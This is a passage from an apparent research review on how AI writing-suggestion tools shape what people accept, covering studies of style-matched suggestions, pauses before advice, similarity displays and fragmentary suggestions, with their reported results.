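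Rejecting the edit does little to help, because one person in ten thousand who keeps "a good long while" barely affects overall variety. That person also still has to send a chattier report to a manager who prefers formal ones. No individual can stop a whole profession's reports from converging, although tools that tailor their suggestions to each writer might slow it down. The gradual loss of voice within a single text is different, because a writer can prevent it by looking at all the edits together.

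Some convergence is welcome. Everyone who accepts the correction "committee" ends up with the same spelling, which helps readers. Writers can also benefit when their text reveals less about them. In Sourati's study, software was six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics after the models had rewritten their texts. Psychologists who study personality through language would lose information, but a job applicant might be glad that an employer could no longer guess their age from a cover letter.

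## Experiments that change the tool

Suggestions tailored to each writer might preserve more variety, but they might also be harder to refuse. Researchers can test this by changing the tool and measuring how often people accept its suggestions. If people reject suggestions because the wording doesn't sound like them, a tool that imitates their style should raise acceptance. A tool that makes people pause should lower it if they have been accepting suggestions without thinking.

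A fall in acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement. Only one of the six experiments discussed here included advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, and that experiment was about food. The other five can show how much people took from a tool, but not whether they chose well. Those five also offered people new text rather than edits to a finished draft.

### Matching suggestions to the writer

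In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 professional writers to write two passages of about 200 words each, with next-sentence suggestions from GPT-4. For one passage, the researchers gave the model a sample of the writer's work to imitate. The writers used the two versions of the tool in random order and learned the difference only afterwards.

Writers accepted suggestions at similar rates from the version that imitated them and the ordinary version. Most preferred the one that imitated them, partly because they had less to revise, but many worried that they would accept too much from it. At least two accepted far more of its suggestions than of the ordinary version's. One accepted 67% compared with 41%, and the other accepted 71% compared with 20%.

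The similar averages are only weak evidence that style doesn't matter. With so few writers, the results are compatible with a difference of about 15 percentage points in either direction. The imitation may also have been too slight to have much effect. When 30 keen readers compared some of the passages, they thought the two versions of the tool preserved the writer's voice about equally well. A model that continues somebody's text picks up some of their style, so the ordinary version may also have sounded fairly similar to the writer.

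Personalising suggestions by content rather than style had a much larger effect in *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 46 people to read two opposing newspaper articles, highlight whatever seemed important and write an argumentative essay. GPT-4.1 offered passages they could insert, drawing only on their own highlights for 24 people and on the full articles for the other 22. Everyone knew which applied to them.

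| Average | Suggestions from the full articles | Suggestions from the person's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (unchanged AI text as a share of the essay) | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Share of suggested passages accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Number of edits | 1,847 | 588 |
| Length of essay | 515 words | 415 words |
| Ownership, out of 7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Much of the fall in edits probably reflects people writing less rather than checking less. Qin and colleagues counted additions as edits, and going by the averages, people added or reworded roughly 150 words in one group and about 30 in the other. The share of accepted AI words that people later revised did not differ reliably between the groups.

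When people's highlights determined the AI's suggestions, they highlighted 45% of the reading material, compared with 5% in the other group, and spent about three minutes longer reading. Qin and colleagues think they highlighted to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles. Choosing the evidence may also have made them more willing to accept its suggestions. However, they did not rate the AI's output as reliably closer to their own ideas than the other group did.

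The two groups spent about the same time writing and were about equally satisfied. The main measured drawback was a weaker feeling of ownership and control. Nobody checked whether the accepted passages were sound, so the experiment can't show whether the extra acceptance was a mistake.

### Style, coaching and ownership

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested style matching with many more people. Each of their 176 participants wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with generic suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a version of the same tool that the researchers presented as a style-and-tone coach. Both versions suggested one sentence at a time, and only on request.

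The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to supply a sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised each sample as five features of style, which the tool's suggestions were meant to follow.

On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Each kind of help was paired with a different task, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. The comparison between people with and without style matching is more reliable because they were randomly assigned to those groups.

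| Average ownership, out of 7 | Without style matching | With style matching |
|---|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 5.58 | 5.68 |
| Proposal, generic suggestions | 4.43 | 4.77 |
| Cover letter, "Emma" | 4.35 | 5.21 |

Without style matching, coaching had no visible benefit, since ownership was about the same for the cover letter as for the proposal. Style matching raised ownership of the cover letter by 0.86 points, but its smaller effect on the proposal could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report an overall gain of 0.43, but that figure includes the email, which had no suggestions to match. They also conclude that style matching helps more when combined with coaching, but the difference between its effects on the cover letter and the proposal could also be due to chance.

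People with style matching also used more of the AI's text. The increase was about five percentage points across all three tasks, which implies about seven points for the two that used AI. So style can affect acceptance, but the effect was modest. Hwang's experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

The extra AI text did not change the ratings of the finished documents. But the raters judged sentence structure, vocabulary, coherence and argument, and couldn't tell whether a claim in a cover letter was true. The ratings therefore can't show whether people had become better or worse at choosing suggestions.

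AI help lowered reported workload by about 0.9 points out of 7 but didn't reliably change how long the tasks took. People were more satisfied with the texts that felt less like their own, with average satisfaction rising from 4.8 out of 7 for the email to 5.4 for the proposal and 5.6 for the cover letter.

A person's style in one kind of writing can also be wrong for another. After one participant supplied a short story about gardening, the tool filled their cover letter with nature metaphors. The finished letter compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes".

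### Why a familiar voice may be harder to refuse

Suppose a tool has learned the chatty style of the person writing about the committee. It suggests "The committee signed off on the plan, but it took us a good long while to get there" instead of a formal revision. The writer might easily have written this sentence, which keeps "us" and "a good long while", but it is just as false as "The committee approved the plan."

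Several of Bhat's interviewees said that one reason to reject a suggestion is that it sounds like somebody else. Style matching removes that reason, but it may also remove a useful warning, because a writer who stops to fix an odd phrase has to reread the sentence and may notice that the claim is wrong. Some of Hwang's writers said they had to supervise the ordinary tool to keep the style consistent, but could concentrate on producing new content with the personalised version.

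People may also like things that remind them of themselves. Qin and colleagues cite psychological research on this tendency, called implicit egotism, as a reason personalised suggestions could lead to over-reliance.

Under the confidence-gap hypothesis, a familiar style may raise the writer's confidence in the tool's version even though the tool has no more information about the meeting. A writer who trusts their own judgement of what happened may extend some of that trust to a sentence that sounds like their own.

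When edits are purely matters of taste, higher acceptance may be what the writer wants. Researchers could test whether style matching also weakens people's judgement of meaning by planting false claims in both matched and unmatched edits. If writers accepted more of the false claims in the matched edits, style matching would have improved the voice but made the text less accurate.

### Making people think before they accept

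Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to stop people from automatically following bad advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made recommendations and correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases.

Some people saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. Another version of the task had no AI.

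| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Advice shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Making people think reduced over-reliance, so inattention seems to be one of its causes. But when the AI was wrong, these people still chose correctly much less often than people without AI. The designs closed a little under half of the gap between people with and without AI. Presumably some people thought about the recommendation and still found it convincing.

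People probably also rejected some good advice, since their overall performance did not improve. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with the other designs. People using those other designs were better at telling good advice from bad, since they followed bad advice 16 percentage points less often and good advice only about 5 points less often. But good advice was three times as common, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. In Tao's classroom trial, by contrast, requiring written reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions without detectably reducing acceptance of sound ones.

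The three designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than pausing. People rated these designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked the designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The designs also take time. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 40 suggested edits would add 20 minutes.

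The researchers also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and found mixed evidence. When the AI was wrong, both these people and the others became better at choosing which ingredient to remove, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking became reliably better at finding the best replacement.

A writer who receives a suggested edit has, in a sense, already decided, because the draft contains their own answer. But they may never have considered whether "mostly agreed with" was more accurate than "approved". A tool could come closer to having the writer decide first by marking "mostly agreed with" and asking them to confirm or revise it before showing its own version. A writer who has just confirmed that the committee only mostly agreed should find it easier to see what is wrong with "approved".

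### Showing people how much they have taken

Another approach is to let writers accept whatever they like but show them how closely their text resembles the AI's. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that does this, based on the measures of wording, structure, meaning and sentiment from their experiment with 47 people.

The measure of wording divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "The committee mostly agreed with the plan" and "The committee approved the plan" share three words ("the", "committee" and "plan") out of seven, for a score of 0.43.

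In the experiment, the average score for similarity of wording was 0.108 when people had seen an AI suggestion and 0.093 when they hadn't. Similarity of structure and sentiment also rose, but the increase in similarity of meaning could have been due to chance. Most of the effect came from an analytical question where the AI supplied a complete answer. On a creative task where it supplied only an outline, the wording score hardly changed (0.087, against 0.082). This may be because people borrow less wording from an outline, but the tasks were also very different.

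People tended to describe the AI's influence in terms of ideas. Of the 37 responses whose writers said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned the direction it gave and 10 mentioned its wording. Welzel and Vincent designed the editor partly to make the less obvious borrowing visible. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars at the side of the screen show how similar their draft is to that text as they type.

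Four students tried the editor while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One tried to bring the bars down. Another was reassured that they had borrowed less of the AI's structure than they expected. A third decided that they "could rely more on it". The display can therefore encourage people to use either more or less AI text, depending on how much they think is acceptable.

The trial had only four students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display changes acceptance on average or how much time it adds. It also didn't test whether the students chose better suggestions. The scores wouldn't measure that well, because accepting either the correct spelling of "committee" or the word "approved" makes a draft more similar to the AI's version. A writer who wanted a lower score could change "lengthy discussion" to "long debate" and leave the false claim in place.

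### Suggestions that need rewriting

A tool can also offer suggestions that writers cannot use unchanged. In *Ai.llude* (Zhou and Sterman, 2024), 27 creative writers, most of them students or recent graduates, each wrote a short story in an editor that offered two kinds of suggestions from GPT-3.5. One was a fluent continuation of the story. The other was a string of four unrelated fragments: a plot development, a detail of the setting, a minor background event and a whimsical line.

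On average, 60% of the words in a fluent continuation remained in the final story, compared with 16% of the words in an unfinished suggestion. Writers also edited the unfinished suggestions more (an average of 795 insertions and deletions, compared with 444), and more of them said they felt the need to rewrite those suggestions.

The difference in words kept overstates how carefully people considered the unfinished suggestions. The four fragments were alternatives, so a writer who used one unchanged would have kept only about 25% of the words. Writers also chose which kind of help to request each time. Some asked for fluent text when they were stuck and fragments when they wanted ideas, so they may have planned to keep less of the fragments.

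Several writers deleted whole suggestions but said that reading them had helped them think about the story. Some of Bhat's interviewees were also influenced by suggestions they had discarded.

The unfinished suggestions took more effort to use, and writers saw them as lower in quality. One writer tried them once and then asked only for fluent continuations. Zhou and Sterman had removed the punctuation and capital letters in an earlier version, but pilot testers found the text too hard to read. People will probably tolerate only a limited amount of inconvenience before they stop using the suggestions.

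The researchers hoped that rewriting would strengthen writers' feeling of ownership, but the number of edits was almost uncorrelated with that feeling. They also did not test whether people kept the better ideas. In a short story there may be no correct choice, and a writer who kept a whole fluent paragraph may have wanted it as it was.

An editing tool could use the same approach by marking "mostly agreed with" and asking whether the committee had voted, without proposing a replacement. The writer couldn't accept "approved" with a single click, and would have to remember what happened at the meeting to answer the question. But many writers would probably ignore the question, as most reviewers at ICLR ignored the AI's comments. The question would also be less useful to a second-language writer who knows what the committee decided but needs help saying it in English.
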